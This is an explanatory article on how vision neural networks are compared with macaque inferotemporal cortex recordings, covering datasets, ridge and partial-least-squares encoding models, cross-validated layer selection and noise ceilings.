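# Comparing artificial vision models with primate inferotemporal cortex

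## IT cortex, its recordings and network features

Inferotemporal cortex, or IT cortex, is a region of the primate temporal lobe whose neurons respond to the objects an animal is looking at. It is the last purely visual stage of the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that primates use to recognize things by sight. Since about 2014, neuroscientists have compared IT cortex with artificial neural networks that learn to classify photographs, because they found that the internal signals of some of these networks can be used to predict how strongly IT neurons will fire. Researchers now have public datasets, standard scores and a ranking of models for this comparison. Critics doubt that good prediction shows that a brain and a network represent objects in the same way. Supporters and critics both use recordings from macaque monkeys and lists of numbers that researchers read out of a network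 while it processes the same pictures.

### The ventral stream

Signals from the eyes enter the cortex mainly at V1, at the back of the brain, and pass through V2 and V4 to IT. *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) describes these areas as a hierarchy in which the identity of an object becomes more explicit at each stage. A V1 neuron behaves roughly like an edge detector for one small patch of the visual field. If the object shifts slightly, a different set of V1 neurons fires, so the V1 population has little tolerance for changes in the image. V4, which supplies most of the cortical input to IT, is intermediate in both selectivity and tolerance.

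IT is at the top of the ventral visual pathway. It receives dense connections from V2 as well as V4 and projects to the perirhinal cortex, the medial temporal lobe and the frontal lobe, which are involved in memory and decisions (Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto, 2025, *Neural correlates of visual learning and object representation in inferior temporal lobe*). Its neurons tend to respond to complex combinations of features. Many respond to a whole object but not to its parts shown alone or in a scrambled arrangement, according to the survey of IT properties in *Invariant visual object recognition*. The same survey reports that a neuron's response to an object typically persists when the object's position, size or contrast changes, and in many cases when the viewpoint changes. These tolerances make IT interesting to modelers. The code is also sparse and distributed. Each neuron fires strongly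 to a few pictures and weakly to many more, and no single neuron represents a category such as "car".

Face cells, the best-known case, respond much more to faces than to anything else. *Learning Invariant Object and Spatial View Representations in the Brain* reports that their responses depend on the facial features being in the right spatial arrangement. Some face cells carry information about whose face it is, others about expression or head movement.

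These properties hold for an adult animal over the course of an experiment, and IT responses are fairly stable across showings of the same picture. However, Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto point out that learning can change these properties and that IT also matters for visual memory. Both points are relevant when comparing IT with a network whose connections are frozen.

### Why IT is the usual target

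Unlike in earlier visual areas, an object's category can be read from activity in IT with a linear classifier, which multiplies each neuron's firing by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. A neuron downstream of IT could plausibly do something similar with its synapses, so the category information in IT counts as explicit. The pixels of an image also contain this information, but not explicitly. The pixels of a car photographed from the side have little in common with those of the same car from the front, and much in common with those of other things photographed against the same street.

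Yamins and colleagues trained such classifiers to sort pictures into eight categories, using either IT or V4 recordings, and compared both with people doing the same task. When every object appeared in a standard view, the V4 classifiers were as accurate as the IT classifiers and the people. As the objects varied more in position, size and pose, the accuracy of the V4 classifiers dropped quickly, while that of the IT classifiers stayed close to human accuracy. The gap between IT and V4 was nearly as wide for pictures in which the objects did not change position, which suggests that it did not arise mainly because V4 neurons cover a smaller part of the visual field than IT neurons and so miss objects that move.

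The fullest evidence comes from *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates* by Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015). They studied core object recognition, which is what a viewer can recognize in a single glance, so they showed each picture for 100 milliseconds at the center of gaze. They built 64 recognition tests and gave them to 104 people. The tests varied widely in difficulty, from telling animals apart from other things to telling one face apart from seven similar ones. They scored each test with d′ (d-prime), a measure of discrimination that corrects for a tendency to answer yes too often. Scores ranged from about 5 (99.4 percent correct) to about 0.5 (60 percent correct).

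They then examined whether the tests that were easy or hard for people were also easy or hard to solve using monkey neural responses. For each test, they fitted linear classifiers to the neural responses to some of the pictures, used the classifiers to label the remaining pictures, and computed a d′ from the errors. They measured success by the rank correlation between the 64 neural d′ values and the 64 human ones. One person's pattern correlated with the pooled human pattern at about 0.93. With roughly 100 or more IT recording sites, the neural pattern was statistically indistinguishable from that of an individual person.

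No population of V4 sites did this, however large, and neither did pixels, a simulation of V1 or the computer-vision algorithms of the time. V4 outperformed people on some tests with standard views but did much worse than them on tests with varied views. On another 32 tests with no variation in position, the correlation with human performance was 0.87 for IT and −0.20 for V4.

Matching the pattern of human performance took fewer sites than matching its accuracy. Majaj and colleagues estimated from their curves that about 529 sites, each averaged over dozens of showings, would equal human accuracy. But a person gets only one showing, and most of their sites pooled several cells. After correcting for both, they estimated that it would take around 60,000 individual neurons, far fewer than the ten million or so that project out of IT.

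This argument assumes that monkeys and humans find the same things difficult, because it compares monkey neurons with human behavior. The test also used average accuracy on each task, which is less demanding than predicting errors on individual pictures. And a readout that is sufficient need not be the one the brain uses. Majaj and colleagues also tried more elaborate codes, which did no better, but they note that their data do not rule these out. Still, the link between IT and behavior has been useful beyond the original tests. Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021), in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, combined it with a model of how single IT neurons change with experience to predict how human recognition shifts after exposure to new visual input. IT is therefore the natural place to check a model of object recognition.

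### How a recording becomes a number

The data of Majaj and colleagues are also among the most widely used for judging networks. Surgeons placed three square arrays in the left hemisphere of each of two macaques, one in V4 and two in IT. Each array has 96 working electrodes, which are 1.5 millimeters long and 0.4 millimeters apart. An electrode picks up the brief voltage pulses, or spikes, of the neurons around its tip, and the recording system logs a spike whenever the voltage crosses a threshold set relative to the background noise. The logged spikes usually come from several neurons, and this pooled signal is called multi-unit activity. A "site" is either one isolated neuron or the pooled spikes of a few neurons at one electrode. Only 16 of the 168 IT sites were single neurons, isolated by sorting the spikes by shape.

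Of the 576 electrodes in the two animals, the experimenters kept the 296 that responded most strongly to a separate set of pictures: the 168 in IT and another 128 in V4. Most of the IT sites are in the posterior and central parts of the region, and only 17 are in the anterior part. Majaj and colleagues found no significant difference between the three parts and pooled them, but "IT" in this dataset means the tissue under two arrays in each monkey, each a little under 4 millimeters across.

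The monkeys kept their eyes on a dot for juice while pictures appeared behind it, each shown for 100 milliseconds and followed by 100 milliseconds of gray. They did not have to recognize anything in the pictures. Each picture was a synthetic grayscale rendering of one of 64 objects (eight each of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables) on a natural background, chosen at random so that it would give no clue to the object. There were 5,760 pictures, each shown at least 28 times and typically about 50.

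Each time a picture was shown, the experimenters counted the spikes at each site from 70 to 170 milliseconds after it appeared. They subtracted the site's average count for a blank screen that day and divided by the standard deviation of its counts across that day's pictures, which removes slow drifts in the recording. They then averaged over repeats, because a neuron's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next. The response of a site to a picture is the mean of (*c* − *b*)/*s* over all showings, where *c* is the count, *b* the blank-screen average and *s* the standard deviation.

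The window starts at 70 milliseconds because the signal takes about that long to reach IT. Earlier areas need earlier windows, so *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* starts counting at 40 milliseconds in V1. Majaj and colleagues shifted the 100-millisecond window and found that the match with human performance held over a range of nearly 100 milliseconds. Cutting the window into slices as short as 10 milliseconds did not improve the match.

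A single spike count seems to be enough for reading out object identity, but it discards the timing of the response. *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* (2026) predicted IT activity from V4 activity at successive moments and found that the best weights early in the response differ from those later on. A network that matches the average response over 100 milliseconds therefore may not match how the response changes within that window.

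### A larger set of photographs

Most studies, including *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, use a public portion of the Majaj data that covers 3,200 pictures and 168 IT sites. These pictures are a small and rather artificial sample of the visual world. The main alternative is the THINGS ventral stream spiking dataset (TVSD), which Papale, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded from V1, V4 and IT in two other macaques and described in *An extensive dataset of spiking activity*. Its 22,248 pictures are photographs of objects in their ordinary surroundings, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. The animals again only had to look, but each photograph stayed up for 200 milliseconds (*A modular semantic-structural pipeline for visual decoding from primate spiking data*).

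*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) reports about 50 showings of each of the 3,200 Majaj pictures. TVSD has a single showing of each of 22,248 photographs, plus 30 showings of each of 100 test photographs. A TVSD site therefore contributes about 25,000 responses and a Majaj site about 160,000, though TVSD covers seven times as many pictures. Recording TVSD was therefore quick, taking four days for one monkey and seven for the other according to *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026). However, each of the 22,248 single-showing responses carries the full noise of one trial, and only the 100 test photographs have averages as reliable as those in the Majaj data.

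The signal is again multi-unit activity. Papale, Wang and colleagues provide it in *THINGS Ventral stream Spiking Dataset (TVSD)* both as a full time course and as a normalized average within a time window, with one number for each electrode and photograph. Users generally filter the electrodes too. For example, Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, kept those whose responses had a reliability above 0.3 across repeats.

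Newer probes can separate individual neurons more often. The *Triple-N dataset*, which Li and colleagues released in 2025, has such recordings from five macaques, but they cover only 1,000 scenes, each shown four to eight times. No existing dataset combines many animals, many pictures and many repeats.

### Layers and features

The other side of the comparison is a vision network, which takes in a picture as a grid of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer turns one array of numbers into another. In a convolutional network, the type that Yamins and colleagues used, a layer slides a set of small filters across its input. At every position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it. The layer then sets sums below a threshold to zero, pools neighboring results into one and rescales them. The next layer does the same to that output, so a number in a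 late layer depends on a large part of the picture and on many successive operations. Vision transformers, a more recent type, cut the picture into patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers and mix information between patches in every layer.

Training sets the network's weights. In the standard case, a program shows the network more than a million photographs from ImageNet, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce classification errors. This training uses no neural recordings. Once it ends, the weights are fixed, so the same picture always produces the same numbers.

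Each of those numbers is the activation of one unit. All the activations of one layer, written in a single row, are that layer's features for the picture, also known as its embedding. The length of the row varies widely. The network that Yamins and colleagues settled on in 2014 had 1,250 units in its top layer. Layers in current networks can be so large that Gokce and colleagues compress their features to 30,000 numbers for their main analyses.

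Comparing a network with IT also requires choosing a layer of the network. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, used the last layer before the output in all 162 networks they studied, reasoning that it is closest to the network's behavior. Gokce and colleagues instead used, for each brain area, the layer that best predicted that area's responses in part of the data. The second method gives every network its best chance of matching IT, but the result describes only one layer, chosen for its resemblance to IT.

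### Two tables with the same rows

Showing the same pictures to the monkeys and to the network produces two tables. In the first, each row is a picture and each column is a recording site. For the public Majaj data, this table has 3,200 rows and 168 columns. In the second, the rows are the same pictures in the same order and the columns are the network's features, 1,250 of them for the 2014 network.

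The two tables have the same rows, one for each picture, but their columns don't correspond. No network feature is built to match, say, the 40th electrode in the second monkey. The tables also differ in width, and one holds normalized spike counts while the other holds activations on an arbitrary scale, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. Any comparison needs a rule for relating the two sets of columns. The usual method is to fit a weighted sum of network features to each site's responses, then test it on pictures that weren't used to choose the weights. This is the same operation used to read "car" from IT firing, except that the network now provides the inputs and the neuron's response is what is predicted. How much of the variation in an IT site's responses to new pictures can a weighted sum of network features reproduce? If it can reproduce most of it, does the network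 represent objects as IT does?

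## How a linear encoding model is fitted and tested

A linear encoding model deals with one recording site at a time. Let *y* be the column of a site's responses to *n* pictures, and let *X* be the table of network features for the same pictures, with *n* rows and *p* columns. The model is

*y* = *Xw* + *ε*

where *w* is a list of *p* weights, one for each feature, and *ε* is the error. The error contains the noise in the recording and any part of the response that no weighted sum of these features can supply. Yamins and colleagues called the weighted sum a "synthetic neuron". Its weights are the only part of the model that they fitted to neural data.

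Fitting the public Majaj data takes 168 such lists of weights, one per site. A layer often has at least ten times as many features as there are pictures, and much of the procedure deals with this imbalance.

### Reducing the features

A convolutional layer with 256 filters, each applied at 14 × 14 positions, produces 50,176 features per image. Most groups compress these features before fitting the linear model.

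*Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) used principal component analysis to reduce each layer's features to 1,000 components. This method finds the mixture of features that varies most across a set of images, then the mixture that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The components were computed from 1,000 ImageNet photographs instead of the pictures the monkeys saw, so the compression is the same however the monkeys' pictures are later divided. The appendix to *Neural Regression, Representational Similarity, Model Zoology & Neural Taskonomy at Scale* (2021) adds that using separate photographs avoids a "double dip" in which the same pictures determine both the components and the regression. It also reports that, for a network with large layers such as VGG16, the calculation can take more than 450 gigabytes of memory for a single layer.

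Another drawback of principal components is that they drop any combination of features that varies little across the ImageNet photographs, even if the responses of some IT site follow it closely.

Random projection compresses a network's features before the regression. Each new feature is a weighted sum of all the original ones, with random weights that are drawn once and then kept fixed. With enough of these sums, the distances between pictures stay almost the same, so a regression on the sums makes almost the same predictions as one on the original features. Gokce and colleagues checked this for the 30,000 sums they use and found that scores in four networks barely differed from those with the original features. In one of the four, they also varied the number of sums. Scores rose quickly, then leveled off, matching the uncompressed result at 30,000 to 50,000 sums.

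### Why ordinary least squares fails

Ordinary least squares finds the weights that minimize ‖*y* − *Xw*‖², the sum of the squared differences between measured and predicted responses. This works well when there are many more pictures than features. But two pictures and three features give two equations for three unknown weights, so infinitely many sets of weights reproduce both responses exactly, and they generally give different predictions for a third picture. The same problem arises with 2,880 pictures and 30,000 features. Many sets of weights fit the training responses perfectly, including the noise, and most of them predict responses to new pictures badly.

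*Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, 2022) uses the formula for the ordinary least squares solution, *w* = (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*, to explain why the method fails. Here *X* contains the features of each picture, *y* the neural responses and *w* the fitted weights. If the features have been centered, *X*ᵀ*X* describes how they vary together across the pictures, and each of its eigenvalues measures the amount of variation along one principal component. Inverting the matrix involves dividing by these eigenvalues. When features outnumber pictures, some eigenvalues are zero and the inverse does not exist. When features are very similar to one another, some eigenvalues are tiny, and dividing by them turns a little noise into a very large weight.

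### Ridge regression

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. It minimizes

‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + *λ*‖*w*‖²

where ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights and *λ* is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

*w* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *λI*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*

where *I* is the identity matrix. The only change is that *λ* is added to every eigenvalue before the division. No eigenvalue is now zero, so there is always exactly one solution.

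The penalty affects some directions more than others. Ridge regression keeps a fraction *σ*/(*σ* + *λ*) of the ordinary least squares fit along a direction with eigenvalue *σ*. If *λ* is 10, it keeps 99 percent along a direction with eigenvalue 1,000, half along one with eigenvalue 10, and 1 percent along one with eigenvalue 0.1. It therefore mostly ignores the directions in which the features vary little, which are also where noise most easily distorts the least squares fit.

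Researchers choose *λ* using the training pictures. They try values spread over several orders of magnitude, fit the weights for each value on some of these pictures, and measure how accurately the model predicts responses to the rest. They then refit on the whole training set with the value that gave the best predictions. The weights fit noise if *λ* is too small and fail to capture some of the signal if it is too large.

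Other penalties are possible. *Category Decoding of Visual Stimuli From Human Brain Activity*, which had about 2,000 training pictures and 100,000 features, used a penalty that sets many weights to zero, on the assumption that only a small number of features matter for each point in a brain scan. Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out that ridge regression has a practical advantage over most such methods because its computationally demanding inversion involves only the features, so a single calculation can be used for every site.

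### Partial least squares

Partial least squares (PLS) replaces the many features with a few components built for the site in question. It weights each feature by its covariance with the site's responses to the training pictures, then sums the weighted features to get the first component. PLS then removes from the features everything the first component accounts for and repeats the step on what remains, which gives a second component uncorrelated with the first. Schrimpf and colleagues predict the response from 25 components. They chose PLS, following Yamins and colleagues, because they found ordinary regression slow and not robust enough with so many features.

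Principal components depend only on the features, so they are the same for every site. PLS components also depend on the responses, and favor combinations of features that both vary a lot and correlate with the site's responses. Using fewer components constrains the fit more, roughly as a larger *λ* does in ridge regression. Schrimpf and colleagues fixed the number of components in advance, but it can also be chosen from the data. *Shape Selectivity of Middle Superior Temporal Sulcus Body Patch Neurons*, a study of macaque neurons that respond to bodies, allowed up to 30 components and chose the best number for each neuron using only the training data.

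Partial least squares (PLS) and ridge regression are both in use. Brain-Score, the open platform that ranks networks against brain data, labels its public IT benchmark "IT-pls" in its software, while Gokce and colleagues use ridge regression. The choice of procedure can matter more than the choice of network. When *Neural Regression* replaced principal components and PLS with random projection and ridge regression, the IT score of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, rose from 0.508 to 0.593. The scores of all 20 networks tested with the new method, including AlexNet, were within 0.05 of one another.

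That comparison is imperfect because the official Brain-Score results also involve choosing a layer using recordings that are not public. The same authors found on mouse data that ridge regression and PLS differed by only 0.004 in explained variance, and that 10 PLS components did about as well as 20 or 30, but that using principal components lowered the score noticeably. The gain for AlexNet therefore probably came much more from the change in compression or choice of layer than from ridge regression itself. Either way, scores from different pipelines cannot be compared directly.

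### Predicting held-out images

A flexible model can fit its training pictures perfectly, so researchers judge it only on its predictions for other pictures, usually with tenfold cross-validation. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019) applied this method to 2,560 of the Majaj pictures in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*. They fitted the weights on 90 percent of the pictures (2,304), predicted the responses to the remaining 256, and repeated this ten times so that every picture was held out once.

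For each site, they then computed the Pearson correlation between the predicted responses *ŷ* and the measured responses *y* over the held-out pictures:

*r* = Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)(*ŷᵢ* − *m*) / √[Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)² Σ(*ŷᵢ* − *m*)²]

where *ȳ* is the mean measured response and *m* the mean prediction. A value of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the responses. The correlation is unaffected if every prediction is too small by the same factor, which suits ridge regression because the penalty shrinks predictions. The other common measure, *R*² = 1 − Σ(*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*)²/Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)², does count such shrinkage as error and can even be negative.

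This gives 168 correlations for each split. Schrimpf and colleagues take the median correlation across sites, because the values are not normally distributed, and then average the medians over the splits. Gokce and colleagues take the mean over sites. Neither the median nor the mean shows whether a network predicts all sites moderately well or some very well and others hardly at all. Published scores usually also correct for noise in the recordings.

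The score also depends on how many pictures are used for fitting. Gokce and colleagues found that, for the same network, each doubling of the number of pictures raised the score by a roughly constant amount. A low score can therefore mean that there were too few pictures to find good weights, even if good weights exist.

Held-out pictures can still show objects that appear in the training set. Kubilius and colleagues divided the pictures so that every object was represented in both the training and the test set. With 64 objects and 2,560 pictures, that is about 36 training pictures and 4 test pictures of each object. The test pictures therefore show the same objects in new poses on new backgrounds. Yamins and colleagues ran a harder test in which they fitted the weights on 32 of the objects and tested them on the other 32. In another, they left whole categories out of the training set. The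 pattern of similarities and differences among the predicted population responses to the pictures still resembled the pattern in the real responses. This is good evidence that the weights had captured more than the identity of particular objects, although it concerns the population as a whole and not the accuracy at each site.

### Choosing the layer

Everything so far applies to one layer of one network. In the four-layer network of Yamins and colleagues, each layer predicted IT better than the one before, so the top layer was the obvious choice. Deeper networks can have hundreds of layers, and the last one isn't necessarily the best predictor. For most of the networks they compared, Kubilius and colleagues reported the layer that best predicted the site responses.

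Using the same test pictures to pick the layer and to report its score makes the score too high. Suppose every layer of a network would score 0.50 with unlimited test pictures, but a limited test set adds a random error of about 0.02 to each score. The highest measured score will then probably come from a layer whose error happened to be positive. If the errors are independent, the best of 5 layers will score about 0.52 on average, and the best of 100 about 0.55. In practice, neighboring layers have similar errors, so the effect is smaller, but it still favors networks with more layers to choose from.

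Nested cross-validation prevents this by keeping the test pictures out of every choice. Gokce and colleagues proceed as follows with the Majaj data:

1. They set aside 320 of the 3,200 pictures as a test set.
2. They divide the other 2,880 into five parts. For each layer, they fit ridge weights on four parts and score the predictions on the fifth, until each part has had its turn.
3. Within each group of four parts, they choose *λ* by leaving out one picture at a time. This is the inner loop that makes the procedure "nested".
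4. They average the layer's scores over the two monkeys and keep the layer with the highest average.
5. They fit the chosen layer's weights on the training pictures and score them on the 320 test pictures.

A chance error in step 2 can still favor the wrong layer, but it no longer raises the reported score, because the test pictures were not used to choose the layer.

Another safeguard is to fix the layer before seeing any data. Kubilius and colleagues did this for their own network, CORnet-S. It has four blocks named after V1, V2, V4 and IT, and they always compared the last block with IT. This put CORnet-S at a slight disadvantage against networks whose best layer they had searched for. However, they chose how many times each block repeats its computation partly by looking at the network's scores, and they also reported its best time point. Fixing the layer therefore doesn't prevent selection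 through the network's design. A fair check needs recordings that weren't used in the design, and they also tested the networks on neurons from two other monkeys.

A layer chosen on one dataset should be a reasonable choice for IT on another, though not always the best one. Gokce and colleagues compared the scores of individual layers on human brain scans and on the macaque recordings in TVSD. For higher visual areas, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.96, and the rank order of layers within each network correlated at 0.83. For areas in the middle of the visual system, the rank-order correlation was lower, at 0.68.

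Dupré la Tour and colleagues raise a more basic objection to choosing only the best set of features. A set that predicts a brain area less well may still contain something that the best set lacks. They recommend fitting several sets together, with a separate *λ* for each, and then dividing the explained variance among them. Applied to a network, this method would allow IT to resemble several layers at once. The usual IT benchmarks don't allow this, partly because anyone who claims that a model maps onto the brain should specify which part of it corresponds to IT.

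### Why the map is linear

Researchers use a linear map to test what a downstream neuron could read out from a network's layer with a weighted sum, the same standard that Majaj and colleagues applied to IT. Gokce and colleagues say they chose a simple readout to measure the structure that is linearly accessible, rather than the most that a powerful decoder could extract.

With a linear map, any nonlinear processing also has to happen in the network. A sufficiently powerful nonlinear map could predict IT responses from pixels alone, but it would have to learn to recognize objects itself, so its success would not be evidence about how well pixels model IT. Dupré la Tour and colleagues make the same argument using pixels and the meaning of a scene, and add that linear maps work better with small datasets. In the Stanford lecture *Model-Brain Mapping Methods*, Kazemian (2025) says that nonlinear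 maps are useful to engineers who want the best predictions but poorly suited to testing theories of the brain.

The comparison has to allow some mixing of network units because the IT neurons of two animals do not correspond one to one, as Kazemian notes. An even stricter test that required each IT site to match a single unit would therefore fail between two brains as well. Researchers disagree about how much mixing to allow.

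A fitted map is only loosely comparable to a downstream neuron. It can combine every feature of a layer, with positive and negative weights of any size, and it isn't constrained by the wiring of a real brain. Linear maps can also be large. Those that Gokce and colleagues fitted had about 230 million weights on average, roughly ten times as many as the nonlinear maps they tried. Linearity restricts the kind of computation the map can do, but with so many weights it can still select and rescale features very freely. The penalty, or in PLS the small number of components, limits this freedom.

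### Two networks with the same information

A small example has four pictures and two features. The first feature, *f*₁, has the values (1, 1, −1, −1) and could indicate whether the object is an animal or a vehicle. The second, *f*₂, has the values (1, −1, 1, −1) and could indicate whether the object is on the left or the right. An IT site responds equally to both features, without noise, so its response relative to its average is *f*₁ + *f*₂, or (2, 0, 0, −2).

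Network A has two units, with activations *f*₁ and *f*₂. Network B has two units, with activations *f*₁ and 0.1 × *f*₂. The two networks contain the same information, since multiplying the activation of B's second unit by 10 turns B into A. Ordinary least squares would predict the site perfectly from either network.

Suppose we now fit both A and B with ridge regression, using *λ* = 4. The two features are uncorrelated, so we can calculate each weight separately as (sum of feature × response) / (sum of feature² + 4). For A, both weights are 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5. For B, the first weight is again 0.5, but the second is 0.4/(0.04 + 4) ≈ 0.099. That unit's activations are also a tenth as large as in A, so it contributes only about 0.01 × *f*₂ to the prediction.

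| Picture | *f*₁ | *f*₂ | Response | Prediction from A | Prediction from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.49 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.00 | −0.51 |

A's predictions are half as large as the responses but exactly proportional to them, so their correlation with the responses is 1.00. B's predictions depend almost entirely on *f*₁ and correlate with the responses at 0.72. New pictures with the same four combinations of features would give the same two scores, so cross-validation would not reveal the problem. PLS behaves similarly. With one component, A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.71, and B matches A only when a second component is added.

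A network scores higher under a regularized map when the features that predict a site's responses have large variance. To match A, B would need a weight of 5 on its second unit, and the penalty discourages weights that large. The score therefore depends both on whether the network contains the right features and on how large their variance is relative to that of its other features.

The example exaggerates the problem, because cross-validation on these noise-free responses would give a *λ* near zero, and B would then score almost as well as A. Real recordings are noisy and real layers have thousands of features, so the best *λ* is usually well above zero and the fit underuses the weaker features. Rescaling every unit to the same variance would also fix B's score, but it does not work for every network. If a network's two units are *f*₁ + 0.1 × *f*₂ and *f*₁ − 0.1 × *f*₂, they already have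 equal variance, so rescaling does not change their relative size, *f*₂ is still weak, and the score is still only 0.73.

This preference may not be a flaw. A real neuron has noisy inputs and would also have difficulty using a signal that barely varies. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, note that training tends to increase a network's variance along directions that are useful for its task, so large variance can be a sign that a feature matters. But they also point out that normalization can change the variance of any direction arbitrarily, so they mainly compared networks of similar design. Across 568 network layers, using PLS on the Majaj recordings, they found that layers whose variance was spread over more directions predicted IT better. A and B differ in this way, since A's variance is divided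 equally between two directions, while nearly all of B's lies along one. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) extends the calculation to any number of features, with a formula for the prediction error that depends on the eigenvalues and on how the neural responses are distributed among the corresponding directions.

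## How noise limits what any model can predict

An IT site's response to the same picture varies between repeats, while a network's features stay the same. A linear encoding model can therefore predict only the repeatable part of the response, as the Gallant Lab notes in *Compute the explainable variance*, a tutorial on encoding models. Even a perfect model would correlate with the recordings at less than 1, and the highest score it could reach is called the noise ceiling. Without knowing the ceiling, a reader cannot tell whether a correlation of 0.60 reflects a poor model or noisy data.

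### The highest possible correlation

Suppose that a site's response to a picture on a single repeat is

response = *s* + *e*

where *s* is the signal, the average response the site would give to that picture over endless repeats, and *e* is the noise, which averages zero and takes a new, independent value on every repeat. The noise includes randomness in the neurons, ongoing activity unrelated to the picture and errors in the recording. Let *S* be the variance of the signal across pictures, *N* the variance of the noise on a single repeat, and *n* the number of repeats (no longer the number of pictures). Averaging over *n* repeats leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise variance by *n*, so the averaged responses have variance *S* + *N*/*n*.

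The derivation of the ceiling in *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026), which uses monkey visual neurons as its example, comes down to three steps:

1. A model's predictions *f* depend only on the picture, so they are unrelated to the noise. Their covariance with the averaged responses is therefore the same as their covariance with the signal, Cov(*f*, *s*).
2. The covariance of two quantities is never larger than the product of their standard deviations (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so Cov(*f*, *s*) ≤ √(Var(*f*) × *S*).
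3. The correlation between predictions and averaged responses is Cov(*f*, *s*) divided by √(Var(*f*) × (*S* + *N*/*n*)). Var(*f*) cancels, which leaves

maximum correlation = √(*S* / (*S* + *N*/*n*))

A model reaches this maximum only if its predictions match the signal exactly, apart from a positive scaling factor and a constant.

By the same algebra, a model's measured correlation equals the ceiling times its correlation with the signal. Dividing the measured correlation by the ceiling therefore estimates the model's correlation with noise-free responses. Squaring this estimate gives the explained variance, the share of the repeatable variation that the model predicts.

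Averaging responses over more repeats of each image raises the noise ceiling, the highest correlation a model's predictions can reach with the measured responses. If the noise variance is four times the signal variance, the ceiling is 0.45 with 1 repeat, 0.71 with 4 and 0.96 with 50. This is why TVSD includes a small set of test photographs with many repeats.

The formula accounts only for noise in the test responses. Noise in the training responses makes the fitted weights less accurate, which also keeps real models below the ceiling.

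### Estimating the ceiling from two halves

Nobody can observe *S* and *N* directly, but repeats make it possible to estimate their ratio. The usual method is to divide the repeats of each picture at random into two halves, average the responses within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages across pictures. This correlation is the site's split-half reliability. The signal is common to both halves, while the noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other. Each half contains *n*/2 repeats, so its noise variance is 2*N*/*n*, and the expected correlation is

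*r*(half) = *S* / (*S* + 2*N*/*n*)

This is too pessimistic about the full data, because averaging all the repeats removes more noise than averaging half of them. Charles Spearman and William Brown published the correction in 1910 for psychological tests, where the problem was to predict how much more reliable a test would become if it had more questions. Repeats now take the place of questions, and pictures the place of the people who sat the test. For a doubling of the data, the Spearman-Brown formula is

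*r*(full) = 2*r*(half) / (1 + *r*(half))

Substituting the expression for *r*(half) gives *r*(full) = *S* / (*S* + *N*/*n*). This is the share of the variance in the averaged responses that comes from the signal. It equals the square of the maximum correlation, so the last step is to take the square root.

The highest correlation a model can be expected to reach with the recordings is the square root of their reliability. The square root is easy to forget because a reliability already looks like a correlation. But a reliability compares two noisy measurements, and the noise in both lowers it. A network's predictions contain no noise of their own, so only the noise in the recordings lowers the correlation between the two.

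*Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* also lists weaknesses of the method. The estimate is biased in small samples and unreliable when the correlation between the two halves is close to zero or negative. The derivation assumes the same number of repeats for every picture, which does not hold for the Majaj data, but researchers still use the formula when the counts are similar or all fairly large. The post gives, from memory, a laboratory rule of thumb of hundreds of pictures with about 50 repeats each, which the Majaj data comfortably meet.

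### Confusing reliability with the maximum correlation

Suppose a site has a signal variance *S* of 1 and a single-trial noise variance *N* of 4, and each picture is shown four times. The averaged responses have a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4/4 = 1. If the repeats are split into two halves, the average of each half has a noise variance of 4/2 = 2, so the halves correlate at 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33. The Spearman-Brown formula raises this to 0.67/1.33 = 0.50 for all four repeats. The square root of 0.50 is 0.71, the maximum correlation between a model's predictions and the averaged responses.

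Suppose a model's predictions correlate with this site's averaged responses at 0.50. The model accounts for 0.50² = 25 percent of the total variance, and the signal makes up 50 percent, so the model explains half of the signal variance. Dividing the correlation by the correct ceiling and squaring the result gives the same answer, since (0.50/0.71)² = 0.50. However, if someone mistakes the reliability of 0.50 for the maximum correlation, the model scores 0.50/0.50 = 1 and appears perfect, even though it misses half of the signal variance. A perfect model would score 0.71/0.50 = 1.41, which is impossible and would reveal the error, but a model with a correlation of 0.50 or less would score no higher than 1, so the error could easily go unnoticed.

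Split-half reliability is expressed as a correlation coefficient, but it gives the maximum variance a model can explain. Treating it as the maximum correlation sets the ceiling too low and makes models look closer to the ceiling than they are. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* (Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart, 2025) shows this with derivations and simulations. It also reports, from a systematic analysis of the literature, that this mistake was the most common interpretation of ceilings estimated from split halves.

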